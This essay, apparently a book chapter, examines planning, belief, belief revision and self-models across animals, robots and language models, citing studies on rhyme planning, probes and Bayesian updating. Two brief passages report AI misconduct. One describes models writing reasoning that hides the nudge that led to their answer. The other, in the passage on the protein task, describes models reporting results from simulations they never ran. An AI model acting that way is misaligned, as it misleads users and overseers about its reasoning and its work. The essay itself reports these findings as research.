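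This looks like trying out each route in the imagination, but the activity could be a by-product that has no effect on the choice. Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody (2017) tested what the hippocampus contributes. Their rats chose between two ports, and each port usually led to one of two water spouts but sometimes to the other. If a choice leads, unusually, to the left spout and the rat gets water there, a rat that repeats whatever was rewarded will choose the same port again. A rat that uses a model of the task will switch to the port that usually leads left. The rats mostly behaved like planners, and did so less when the experimenters silenced part of the hippocampus. Together, these findings are probably the strongest evidence that a non-human animal plans, though they come from a very simple task with heavily trained animals.

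### Search in game programs

Engineers built the steps of planning into some AI systems. A chess program generates possible moves, works out the positions they lead to, scores those positions and picks the best move. DeepMind's AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second when it beat the leading chess program of 2017, which examined about 60 million. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, learns its own model of a game and then searches that model. These programs meet all three conditions that Adlam and colleagues set, but only within the games they play.

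Strong play alone doesn't show that a system searches through possible moves. Anian Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network to judge chess moves directly, and without any built-in search it reached a grandmaster's rating in fast online games against people. We would have to examine the network's internal workings to tell whether it runs a search inside its layers or has learned to choose good moves without looking ahead.

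Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned only from rewards over 250 million moves, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure.

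For each square, Bush and colleagues trained a simple linear formula to predict from the network's activity whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. It was far more accurate than formulas given only the board. Together, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets, often before the player had moved. The paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time. In one case the network started on a short route that turned out to be blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers altered the activity to encode a different plan, they could steer the player to carry it out. The network's ability to play better with extra computing time emerged during training at the same time as the plans.

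This is good evidence that the network uses its model. It passes something like an internal version of the devaluation test, and the discarded route suggests that it also evaluates the plans it forms. But the evidence on evaluation comes mainly from inspecting examples, and Sokoban is a tiny world in which the result of every move is certain.

### Rhymes chosen ahead

A language model produces one token at a time, but a writer who doesn't think about a couplet's rhyme until the last word will often find that nothing fits. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with a line ending in "starving rabbit". Before it began that second line, the researchers found activity that represented "rabbit". When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".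 When they inserted a representation of "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green".

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) notes that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one private model, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. The researchers used a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another, then added it at a single position near the end of the first line. This usually changed the rhyme at the end of the second line, and also changed the words leading up to it. They also removed the first line and the last word from couplets the models had written, and asked the models to fill in the last word. The models supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance,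 so the second lines had led towards it. The researchers concluded that this kind of planning is universal and starts at about a billion weights.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) are more cautious. They count something as a plan only if it both causes the model to write the planned word and shapes the words before it so that it fits. They first tested a very short plan. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because the next word is "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family, the smallest models always wrote "a", and only the model with 14 billion weights usually got "an" right. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the activity that represented "accountant", the large model did worse, and when they strengthened it in models that had failed, those models improved. Changing how a model represents a word it hasn't written yet changes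 the word it writes now, much as changing the pellets changes what the rat does.

With couplets, by contrast, the models in most cases seemed to write most of the second line with little planning, then look back for the required sound near the end. Altering the activity for the rhyme at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for ordinary rhyming. But the second lines they wrote after this change led to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did.

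*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) helps to explain why these studies disagree. Ma and Rui found that in larger models from three families, a linear formula could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, they copied in the activity from a run with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then took the other rhyme 63 per cent of the time. In every other model they tested, including one with 70 billion weights, the copying had almost no effect. The rhyme in those models depended instead on the activity at the last word of the first line, even though the activity at the line break also contained information about it.

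This affects how to read the result of Maar's group, since changing the word "fright" will change a later rhyme even if the model only looks back at "fright" when it needs one. Their test with the first line removed is harder to explain without planning, so some models probably do prepare for rhymes a little. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) similarly describes the planning observed in models in use as mostly short-term, although training on the next token should in principle teach them to plan whole sequences. Most of these experiments used fairly small models, and several found that planning increases with size, so they provide little evidence about the limits of the largest ones.

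Picking a rhyme in advance also falls short of planning as defined here. It requires the model to choose a word and write towards it, but none of these experiments shows the model predicting how two different lines would turn out and choosing the better one.

Language models can plan more openly, in writing. A model may list two ways to fix a program, work out what each would break, and pick one. Models spend a fixed amount of computation on each token, and sceptics have argued that such a system can't really reason, but a model gets a thousand times as much computation if it writes a thousand tokens before it answers. The written comparison doesn't always determine the choice, though. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers without mentioning the nudge. Tamera Lanham and colleagues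 (2023) inserted mistakes into a model's written reasoning. On some tasks the final answer usually changed to match, so the model was using what it had written. On others the answer hardly ever changed, because the model had in effect already decided.

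## What it takes to believe and to revise a belief

If someone puts a mistake into a model's written reasoning and the answer stays the same, then the answer doesn't depend on some of the information in that reasoning. A system can store a lot of information without using it, as a library does. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for distinguishing believing something from merely storing it, and most of them concern how widely the system can use the information.

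### From stored information to belief

English speakers notice that "Who do you think that left?" sounds wrong, though few can say why. Their brains must store some rule against it. Stich argued in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) that a stored rule like this is not a belief, even though it helps to produce beliefs about which sentences are correct. He imagined someone who believes that if a certain grammar rule holds, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. Her brain stores that rule and applies it whenever she talks, yet she never concludes that Chomsky is mistaken. If she believed the rule, she could draw that conclusion at once. Beliefs can be used in many different inferences, which Stich called "inferential integration".

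His other mark of belief was access to consciousness. An essay on the Brains blog, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes how someone could have this mark without the other. They might be conscious of the rule and sincerely judge it true, but still not be disposed to infer anything about Chomsky. Conscious access matters mainly to those who tie belief to experience, but we can look for inferential integration in any system.

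The philosopher Gareth Evans compared a rat that avoids a poisonous food with a man who believes the food is poisonous. The rat's state only makes it avoid the food. The man's belief also makes him avoid the food if he wants to live, but if he had other goals, the same belief could lead him to feed it to an enemy or take a little to get a day off work.

Evans also held that thoughts have parts that the thinker can recombine. Anyone who can think that Ann is tall and that Bob is tired can also think that Ann is tired. The frog that snaps at flies probably can't recombine parts in this way. Its state may represent a fly in front of it now, but nothing suggests that the frog can combine "fly" with "yesterday" or "behind the log".

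Tamar Gendler treated sensitivity to evidence as a mark of belief. Visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon tremble as they step onto it, although they know it will hold them. More evidence of its strength doesn't stop the trembling, so Gendler denied that the trembling comes from a belief that the walkway is dangerous. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* replies that spoken judgements and gut reactions don't differ so sharply. People's spoken judgements often resist evidence too, and their gut reactions can be more intelligent than they seem, so both are imperfectly sensitive to evidence.

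Eric Schwitzgebel argues that believing something means having a typical set of dispositions, such as saying it, acting on it, drawing conclusions from it and feeling surprised if it turns out false. He describes a driver who learns that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. The driver would tell anyone who asked that it is closed, but out of habit he keeps setting off towards it. He has some of the dispositions and lacks others. On Schwitzgebel's account, once we have listed which ones he has, there is no further question of whether he really believes that the bridge is closed. Many animals and machines may also have only some of the dispositions that make up a belief, with no further question of whether they really have it.

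### Does a believer need the concept of belief?

Davidson's requirements for belief were much stricter. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and that it can have this concept only if it has language. He supported the first claim with the example of a man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson took this surprise to mean that the man notices a contrast between what he believed and how things are, which he can do only if he can think of his earlier state as a false belief.

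But the man can change his mind without thinking about his earlier thought. He only has to stop believing that the coin is there and perhaps look somewhere else. A monkey's dopamine neurons respond when expected juice fails to arrive. Davidson could say that this isn't surprise in his sense, but then he needs another reason why every believer must be capable of that kind of surprise.

Roskies considers several possible meanings of "having the concept of belief." One is understanding that other people's beliefs can be false. In the standard test, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and someone moves it while he is out. Most three-year-olds fail, predicting that he will look where the chocolate is now, yet they obviously have beliefs. The phrase could instead mean something weaker, such as grasping that the world may differ from how it seems, but it is doubtful that this requires language. Roskies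 concludes that Davidson's two steps, that belief requires having the concept of belief and that having the concept requires language, are both plausible only if "having the concept" changes meaning between them.

Experiments with food-caching birds also suggest that animals can combine old and new information without language. Nicola Clayton, Kara Yu and Anthony Dickinson (2003) let scrub-jays hide crickets and peanuts, and later gave them evidence that crickets rot sooner than the birds had learned. When the jays went back to places where they had hidden food before this discovery, they searched more for peanuts. They seem to have combined an old memory of what was where with a new fact about crickets, a modest case of inferential integration. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a bird that had only come to like crickets less might behave similarly.

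Language models, by contrast, talk fluently about beliefs. Davidson wouldn't have considered that enough to make them believers, because he also thought that a believer's words and thoughts get their content from dealings with other speakers and a world they share, which Swampman never had.

### Two norms for changing one's mind

Besides Bayes' rule, the main theory of how beliefs *should* change in response to evidence is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls it the dominant theory of belief revision. AGM has no degrees of belief. It represents a person's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything that follows from them, and K * p is the set she should have after learning p.

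AGM has eight postulates. The new set of beliefs must contain p and everything that follows from the set. It must be consistent unless p contradicts itself, which matters because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. As *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) explains, two of the postulates together imply that if p is compatible with K, the person should add p and its consequences and give up nothing. The wording of p must make no difference, and the last two postulates govern learning two things together. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, notes that people break these rules, but that they are irrational by the theory's standards when they do.

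The guiding idea of AGM, a theory of belief revision, is to accept the new information, stay consistent and give up as little as possible. Suppose a woman believes that today is Tuesday and that a certain bridge is open every Tuesday, and therefore that the bridge is open. A colleague she trusts tells her that it is closed. Under AGM, she must accept this, so she can't keep both of the beliefs that together imply the bridge is open. If she holds the belief about the day more firmly than the rule about the bridge, because she has just looked at a calendar, she should give up the rule. Her unrelated beliefs, such as what the colleague's name is, should stay as they were.

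To apply Bayes' rule, suppose she thought there was a 4 per cent chance that the bridge was closed even though it was Tuesday, a 1 per cent chance that it was closed because she had the wrong day, and a 95 per cent chance that it was open. Her colleague would report a closure 95 per cent of the time if the bridge were closed, and 1 per cent of the time if it were open. We multiply each starting probability by the chance of the report in that case, which gives 0.038 for a closure on a Tuesday, 0.0095 for the wrong day and 0.0095 for an open bridge. Dividing each by their sum gives the new probabilities.

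| Possibility | Before the report | After it, by Bayes' rule | After it, by AGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is Tuesday and the bridge is open | 95% | 17% | given up |
| It is Tuesday but the bridge is closed | 4% | 67% | believed |
| It is not Tuesday and the bridge is closed | 1% | 17% | still disbelieved |

Both norms lead her to blame the rule more than the calendar. In AGM this result comes from an extra ranking of how firmly she holds each belief, while in the Bayesian version it comes from the starting probabilities. The Bayesian version also leaves a 17 per cent chance that the colleague is wrong, which AGM cannot represent.

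AGM also handles weak evidence poorly. If a stranger's rumour that a bridge is closed is only twice as likely when the bridge is closed as when it is open, Bayes' rule raises the chance of a closure from 5 per cent to about 10. AGM either accepts the rumour completely or doesn't apply. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) lists this complete acceptance of new information among the criticisms of the theory. It also lists the criticisms that AGM keeps no record of which beliefs support which others and has almost no rules for how one revision should affect the next.

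The postulates don't even guarantee that she gives up as little as possible. Suppose that whenever a report contradicts her beliefs, she drops everything except the report and what follows from it. After hearing about the bridge, she would lose even unrelated beliefs, such as what her own name is. This rule, called full meet revision, satisfies all eight postulates. AGM therefore relies on the ranking of beliefs to determine much of what she keeps, but it doesn't specify where the ranking should come from.

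Bayes' rule, conversely, cannot revise a certainty. If the woman had given a closure a probability of zero, no number of reports could raise it, because zero times anything is zero. AGM was built for this case, where someone fully believes something and then learns that it is false. The Bayesian also has to supply all the starting probabilities. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that two people with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same observation. This makes it hard to judge a revision irrational without knowing a great deal about what the believer thought before.

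### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationists hold that belief is a pattern that makes behaviour predictable, so they can test for belief without knowing how a system works. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine language models this way, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, using 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model read details about a patient, such as age and blood pressure history, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, it read the design of a social science experiment and had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

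The model received 16 separate prompts for each case. Three asked how probable the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges or as a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 were four decisions, each put in three ways. For example, the three versions of one decision might tell the model to screen if the chance of disease is at least 20 per cent, offer a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise, or say that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. Someone who maximises the expected result should say yes to all three whenever the probability is above 20 per cent.

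Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For each kind of decision, they related z to the probability P of a yes by

ln [P / (1 − P)] = α + β × ln [z / (1 − z)]

with β greater than zero. They estimated α and β for each kind of decision from other cases. A higher z must therefore always make a yes more likely, and the yes becomes the likelier answer at some threshold. The formula has to be this simple for the test to mean anything, because a single number with unlimited decimal places could encode any set of answers if the decoding rule were complicated enough.

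For each new case, they estimated z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Letting z be two numbers instead of one made no detectable difference.

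Smolin and Wilder's formula, when fitted to two domains and two ways of posing the decision, also predicted the strongest models' answers in the third domain and the third way with high accuracy. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest model.

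Earlier studies found less agreement between models' stated beliefs and their actions. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model can report its uncertainty accurately and still act inconsistently with the report, and that models tend to follow their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops a way to check for such gaps. If a stated belief contains everything the model used in deciding, then the decision should tell us nothing more about the truth once we know the belief. Smolin and Wilder applied a version of this check to their inferred number and found only small violations in the most capable models. Their results may differ from earlier work partly because they treat each answer as a noisy measurement of a belief and not as the belief itself.

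Smolin and Wilder tested whether ascribing beliefs to language models helps to predict the models' behaviour. They accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models believe anything. A simple medical risk calculator, for example, could pass the test for kidney disease perfectly by turning a patient's age and blood pressure into one number and comparing it with 16 thresholds, although it could do nothing else with the number. The language models did much more, because the same model handled patients, games and experiments. But the experiment tested only how one estimate guides several decisions about the same yes-or-no question. It didn't test whether the model would combine the estimate with other beliefs to reach a new conclusion, as Stich required.

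### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal activity, usually with a probe. This is a small program that reads the activity while the model processes a sentence and estimates whether the model treats that sentence as true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

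The first is accuracy. On subjects where the model should have learned the facts, the probe's readings should mostly be right, since otherwise true beliefs can't explain why the model performs well. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe that did well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", but none of their sentences contained negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they had trained the probe on other negated sentences. The probe had evidently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

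Coherence requires a model that strongly believes a sentence to disbelieve its negation, and the reading to stay the same when the sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Collin Burns and colleagues used a form of coherence to find a probe without labelling any sentences as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein object that many properties other than truth are just as coherent. For example, "most Westerners believe this" usually holds for a sentence or its negation, but not both. In their tests, the Burns probe also performed poorly on negated sentences.

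Uniformity here means that the same method of reading beliefs should work for geography, arithmetic and every other subject. The evidence for this was mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern of activity separating true from false sentences about cities could differ when the sentences were negated. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler later explained much of this difference with two patterns, one that follows truth whether or not the sentence is negated and another that reverses with negation. That makes the representation more uniform than it first seemed, though sentences also vary in ways other than negation.

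Finally, the model has to use the state as a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers change the model's activity so that it represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as false instead of true, the model should recommend something else. Marks and Tegmark made a similar change to models' activity, and this changed whether the models called sentences true or false. This is evidence that the models use the state, but only for judging sentences, which is a single project in Evans's terms.

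No probe that Herrmann and Levinstein considered clearly met all four standards. The difficulty is partly circular, because researchers need examples of what a model believes to check a probe meant to reveal its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that ascribing beliefs to present language models is difficult at best, and that there may sometimes be no definite answer. For example, a prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead have changed what it believes.

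Some researchers therefore test more directly whether a model's beliefs are integrated. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) treats a belief as structured only if the model also gets related facts right. A model that can name a city's country but gets its language, currency and continent wrong may have memorised the answer without having much of a belief.

### How language models revise

A language model's beliefs could change when developers alter its weights or when a user gives it new information in the text it is working on.

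Hase and colleagues examined the first way, which researchers call model editing. Typically, a researcher adjusts the weights until the model completes a certain sentence differently. But it can be unclear what else should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, for example, it isn't clear whether both should become American, Canadian or something else. An edit also comes with no source or context that would help the model assess its reliability. Training on fixed text doesn't require a model to revise its beliefs, so a few more steps of similar training may not trigger any process of revision.

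To measure the effect, the researchers trained a small model with 83 million weights on text describing 100,000 facts about an invented world, in which a person's education made certain occupations more likely. They could then calculate what an ideal Bayesian would conclude from any change. In one test they edited where a woman had studied, which should have changed her most probable occupation from film producer to politician. The model learned the new place of study but still gave her occupation as film producer. Across all the edits that should have changed a related answer, the model reproduced the edited fact every time but got the related answer right only 1 per cent of the time.

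This is a severe failure of integration, but it comes from a very small model and one method of editing. It is also a strange test of rationality, because the edit gave the model no evidence and only forced it to produce a new sentence. If a surgeon could make a person say "I studied in San Salvador" by adjusting her brain, we wouldn't expect her to revise her other beliefs about her career.

A model that reads new information in its input is more like a person learning from a colleague. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares the change in a model's stated odds after it sees evidence with the change that Bayes' theorem requires, given the model's other probabilities. Larger models came closer to the required change. Another check relies on the fact that a model can't learn about the world from its own guesses. Suppose a model gives heads a 60 per cent chance,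 makes up outcomes with that probability and then reads them as if they were real. Its later predictions should still average 60 per cent. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that a 2024 study found that modern models violated this condition.

The most recent measurements separate models that answer immediately from models that reason first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first tested whether models' probabilities are coherent. If someone gives a 60 per cent chance to one outcome and 50 per cent to the only alternative, a bookmaker can sell them bets on both for a total of 1.10, and the bets will pay out exactly 1 whichever outcome occurs. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, they could construct Dutch books in more than half of the 30 scenarios for almost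 every model and type of error. When they asked the same questions within one conversation, this fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma 4 31B.

The researchers then tested how models update their beliefs. In one task, the model had to identify an unfamiliar kind of protein from up to six experiments, given the starting probabilities and exactly how likely each result was for each protein. In the other, it had to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and the researchers compared its conclusions with those that followed from its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. Without reasoning, every model strayed far from Bayes' rule in both tasks. By the end, the models gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian who chose the experiments or questions did.

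When the models could reason before answering, they came close to the exact result for the proteins, and one stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about the animals. A harder version of the protein task had no exact formula. The models correctly identified that it needed a simulation but could not run one, and some reported results from simulations they had never run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could write and run programs, it matched the Bayesian.

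The protein task is close to a math exercise, since the model is given every number it needs. A model that does well at it can apply Bayes' rule, but might not use the rule to revise its own beliefs. The animal game is a better test of that because the model supplies the likelihoods itself, and performance improved less there. Most of the models were fairly small, so these results probably understate what the largest models can do.

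People do poorly on such tests too. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards told people about two bags of poker chips, one with 70 per cent red chips and the other with 70 per cent blue. Someone draws 12 chips from one of the bags, putting each back, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. The odds that this is the mostly red bag are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. A typical person says 70 or 80 per cent. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and 85 per cent of the people they asked thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Nobody concludes from these failures that people have no beliefs, so the same failures can't by themselves show that language models have none.

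Hase and colleagues nonetheless judged in 2024 that models were much less coherent than people, and some of their failures have no close human parallel. A person who secretly picks an animal for a guessing game normally keeps the same one in mind. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes how a model's hidden choice can drift from one animal to another during the game while all its answers remain consistent. Models also contradict themselves between conversations in a way that is unlike ordinary human inconsistency. A woman who learns that the bridge is closed still knows it when she talks to somebody else an hour later. A language model that learns it from one user starts the next conversation with the same weights, so it believes what it did before unless someone has saved the information and put it into the new text.

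## What a model of oneself adds

A woman who hears that the bridge is closed can change her mind about the bridge and also notice that she has changed her mind. To notice it, she needs a representation of her own beliefs, and Davidson thought that every believer must be capable of something like this. Engineers and biologists also ascribe self-models to robots and ants, but they mean something much simpler. It therefore helps to distinguish five things called self-models.

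### Five kinds of self-model

A model of the body represents the size, shape and position of its parts. People use one to duck under a branch in the dark. The model can be wrong, as when people who have lost an arm still feel it, which many do. Planning a movement usually requires a body model, because what a movement achieves depends on the body that makes it. A chess program can plan without one because the rules determine what each move does.

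Brains also keep copies of their own motor commands. When a person glances to the left, the image on her retina slides to the right, but the world seems to stay still because her brain allows for the movement it commanded. If she pushes gently on the side of her eyeball instead, the world seems to jump because her brain sent no command to the eye muscles. Any animal that predicts what it will sense while it moves needs a copy like this, as the electric fish do, but a stationary system that predicts the weather doesn't.

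Even a small animal can keep track of its own position surprisingly well. Desert ants take winding routes in search of food and then run straight home, apparently measuring distance by something like counting steps. Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues (2006) let ants walk 10 metres from their nest to some food, then glued stilts to some ants' legs and shortened the legs of others. On the way back, the ants on stilts ran about 5 metres too far, and those with shortened legs stopped about 4 metres short. An ant therefore has a state that represents its own position and can be wrong. Planning a route requires such a state, because travellers can't use a map to choose a direction until they know where they are on it.

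Predicting one's own choices matters when a plan has several steps. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor asks to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, but if he accepts, he will never write it and nobody will review the book. If he plans without predicting this, he will accept, which is worse than declining. A chess program predicts its own choices simply, by assuming that it will play the best move it can find at every later turn.

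Finally, a model of oneself can represent one's own beliefs. Ordinary belief revision doesn't need this, because Bayes' rule only requires the old probabilities and the evidence. It becomes necessary when the evidence concerns the believer. Suppose a man starts a rumour that the bridge is closed, and a week later a stranger repeats it to him. He has to remember that the belief started with him to see why he shouldn't count this as new evidence. Similarly, a pilot who learns that her oxygen is low should trust her own arithmetic less.

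Some animals may have a simple version of this ability. Robert Hampton (2001) showed monkeys a picture and later let them either take a memory test, which earned them a peanut if they passed, or skip it for a less attractive reward. They did better on tests they had chosen than on tests he forced on them, and they usually declined the test if he hadn't shown them a picture. But they could have declined because the memory was faint, without representing it as a memory.

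### The case that self-models mark off minds

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that the brain contains an "attention schema", a simplified model of its own attention. It is hard to control something without a model of how it behaves, and the brain constantly has to control its attention. The schema leaves out the neurons and depicts attention as a kind of inner grasp of things, which in Graziano's view is why people are sure they have an awareness they can't explain. Andrew Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained an artificial network to catch a falling ball using a small movable window of clear vision. It learned well only if it also received a description of the window's position. This supports the claim about control, though not the claim about awareness.

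Thomas Metzinger argued in *Being No One* (2003) that there are no selves, only self-models that their owners can't recognise as models. A person looking at a map knows it is a map, but she takes herself to be the person her self-model depicts. On this view, only a system with such a model has a point of view, because only such a system represents itself as seeing and acting on the world. Like Graziano, Metzinger was mainly concerned with experience.

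The philosopher Jenann Ismael makes the most relevant argument about thought. Her paper *Why physics should care about the mind* contrasts behaviour that a constant signal guides directly, as when a baseball player runs to catch a ball, with behaviour that draws on stored information and complex goals. She thinks physicists can describe the player much as they describe Watt's governor, but need to talk about representation when behaviour depends on such information and goals. The paper mentions representing one's own states only as one ability among many. Her earlier book, *The Situated Self*, gave self-representation a larger role. A creature that pools information from many places and times into one picture of the world can use that picture for any goal, but only if it can locate itself in the picture.

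This is a good reason to think that a flexible agent needs a sense of where it is and what it can do. But if that were enough for a mind, the ant would have one, and so would a phone with satellite navigation. If we instead require a mind to represent its own beliefs, we exclude many small children. Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington (1988) showed three-year-olds a sweet tube that turned out to contain pencils. When asked what they had first thought was inside, many of the children said pencils. They had revised a belief but couldn't represent the one they had given up.

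People can also lose much of their self-model and still have a mind. A virus destroyed Ian Waterman's sense of touch and limb position below the neck when he was 19. At first he couldn't control his body, and he learned to walk again by watching his limbs, but his thinking was unaffected. People also need no information about themselves for much of their thinking, such as working out 17 × 6 or wondering why the dinosaurs died out.

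### A robot that worked out its own shape

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson (2006) built a robot that shows how much a self-model can do without much of a mind. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured its tilt. Its program didn't specify how the parts fitted together.

The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. The program then produced 15 candidate models, each a simulated body with its parts joined in some arrangement, and adjusted them to fit the recorded tilt. It searched for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, and the program used the result to improve the candidates. After 16 movements and about 250,000 simulations, the program used a finished model to search for a way of moving forward, which the robot tried on the floor.

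The program found the right arrangement of parts in 13 of 30 runs, compared with only 7 or 8 when it used random movements, depending on the procedure. Choosing informative experiments therefore helped, but most runs still ended with the wrong arrangement. The researchers continued with the run whose candidates agreed best, which had produced an accurate model, and removed the lower part of one leg. The program kept the arrangement it had found and adjusted the sizes of the parts. Its estimates of the shortened leg's length, which was 9.7 centimetres, were wrong by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 with random movements. The new model led to a new gait that let the robot move forward again.

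By the definitions used here, this robot does a lot. Its model can be wrong, and evidence corrects it. The robot also plans, since its program predicts and compares the results of different movements before the robot makes one. Yet few people would call it a mind, apparently because it is so narrow. It uses its model to answer one question about one body, for one goal that the researchers chose. A person who hurts her leg can also conclude that she will be late and should phone ahead, but the robot can't combine the fact that its leg is short with any other fact.

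### Why nothing can predict itself completely

No self-model can predict everything its owner will do. Suppose someone announces that a woman will take the left-hand path, and she is determined to prove them wrong. If f(x) is what she does after hearing forecast x, the forecast is true only if f(x) = x. But f(left) is right and f(right) is left, so either forecast would be false once announced. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of her brain could work out how she would respond to each announcement, but still couldn't announce a true forecast.

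A lamp wired to do the opposite of whatever forecast we type in would make our forecast wrong just as reliably, so the problem doesn't depend on free will or chance. The same problem arises for a system that forecasts its own choice, if the forecast can influence the choice.

The physicist David Wolpert (2008) proved a more general limit. He defined an inference device as anything we can set up in various ways to give a yes-or-no answer. The device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup makes it answer "yes" exactly when the quantity has that value. Every device fails for some quantity. For example, no device can correctly say whether its own answer will be "no", because answering "yes" makes "no" the correct answer, and answering "no" makes "yes" correct.

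Two devices that we can set up independently also can't both infer each other's answers. If they could, we could set up the first to answer yes exactly when the second does, and the second to answer yes exactly when the first answers no, which is impossible. The proof requires no assumptions about the laws of physics or the power of the devices, and it applies to observing and remembering as well as predicting.

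These limits still allow much self-knowledge. A person can correctly forecast that she will get up at seven if she has no wish to defy the forecast. Someone else can also predict what she will do, without telling her. Even a public forecast that changes behaviour can be right. Suppose a party would get 70 per cent of the vote if no poll were published, but loses 0.4 points for every point that a published poll gives it, because its supporters become complacent. A published forecast of 50 per cent will be correct, since 70 − 0.4 × 50 = 50. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that a correct public forecast always exists if people's reaction changes gradually with the forecast. The determined woman is different because her reaction switches abruptly. No sensible criterion for having a mind can demand complete self-knowledge, and these limits can't separate minds from other things, since they apply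 equally to lamps.

### Language models that predict their own answers

A language model can forecast in one conversation what it would answer in another, so the forecast can't affect the answer. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to do this. In a typical question, the model was given an unfinished sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and had to give the second letter of the word it would say next. If the model would say "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

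Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions from 33 to 49 per cent. The researchers then trained models to predict one another from the same kind of examples. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama predicting GPT-4o. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35 per cent against 22), although they had given it no new examples of prediction.

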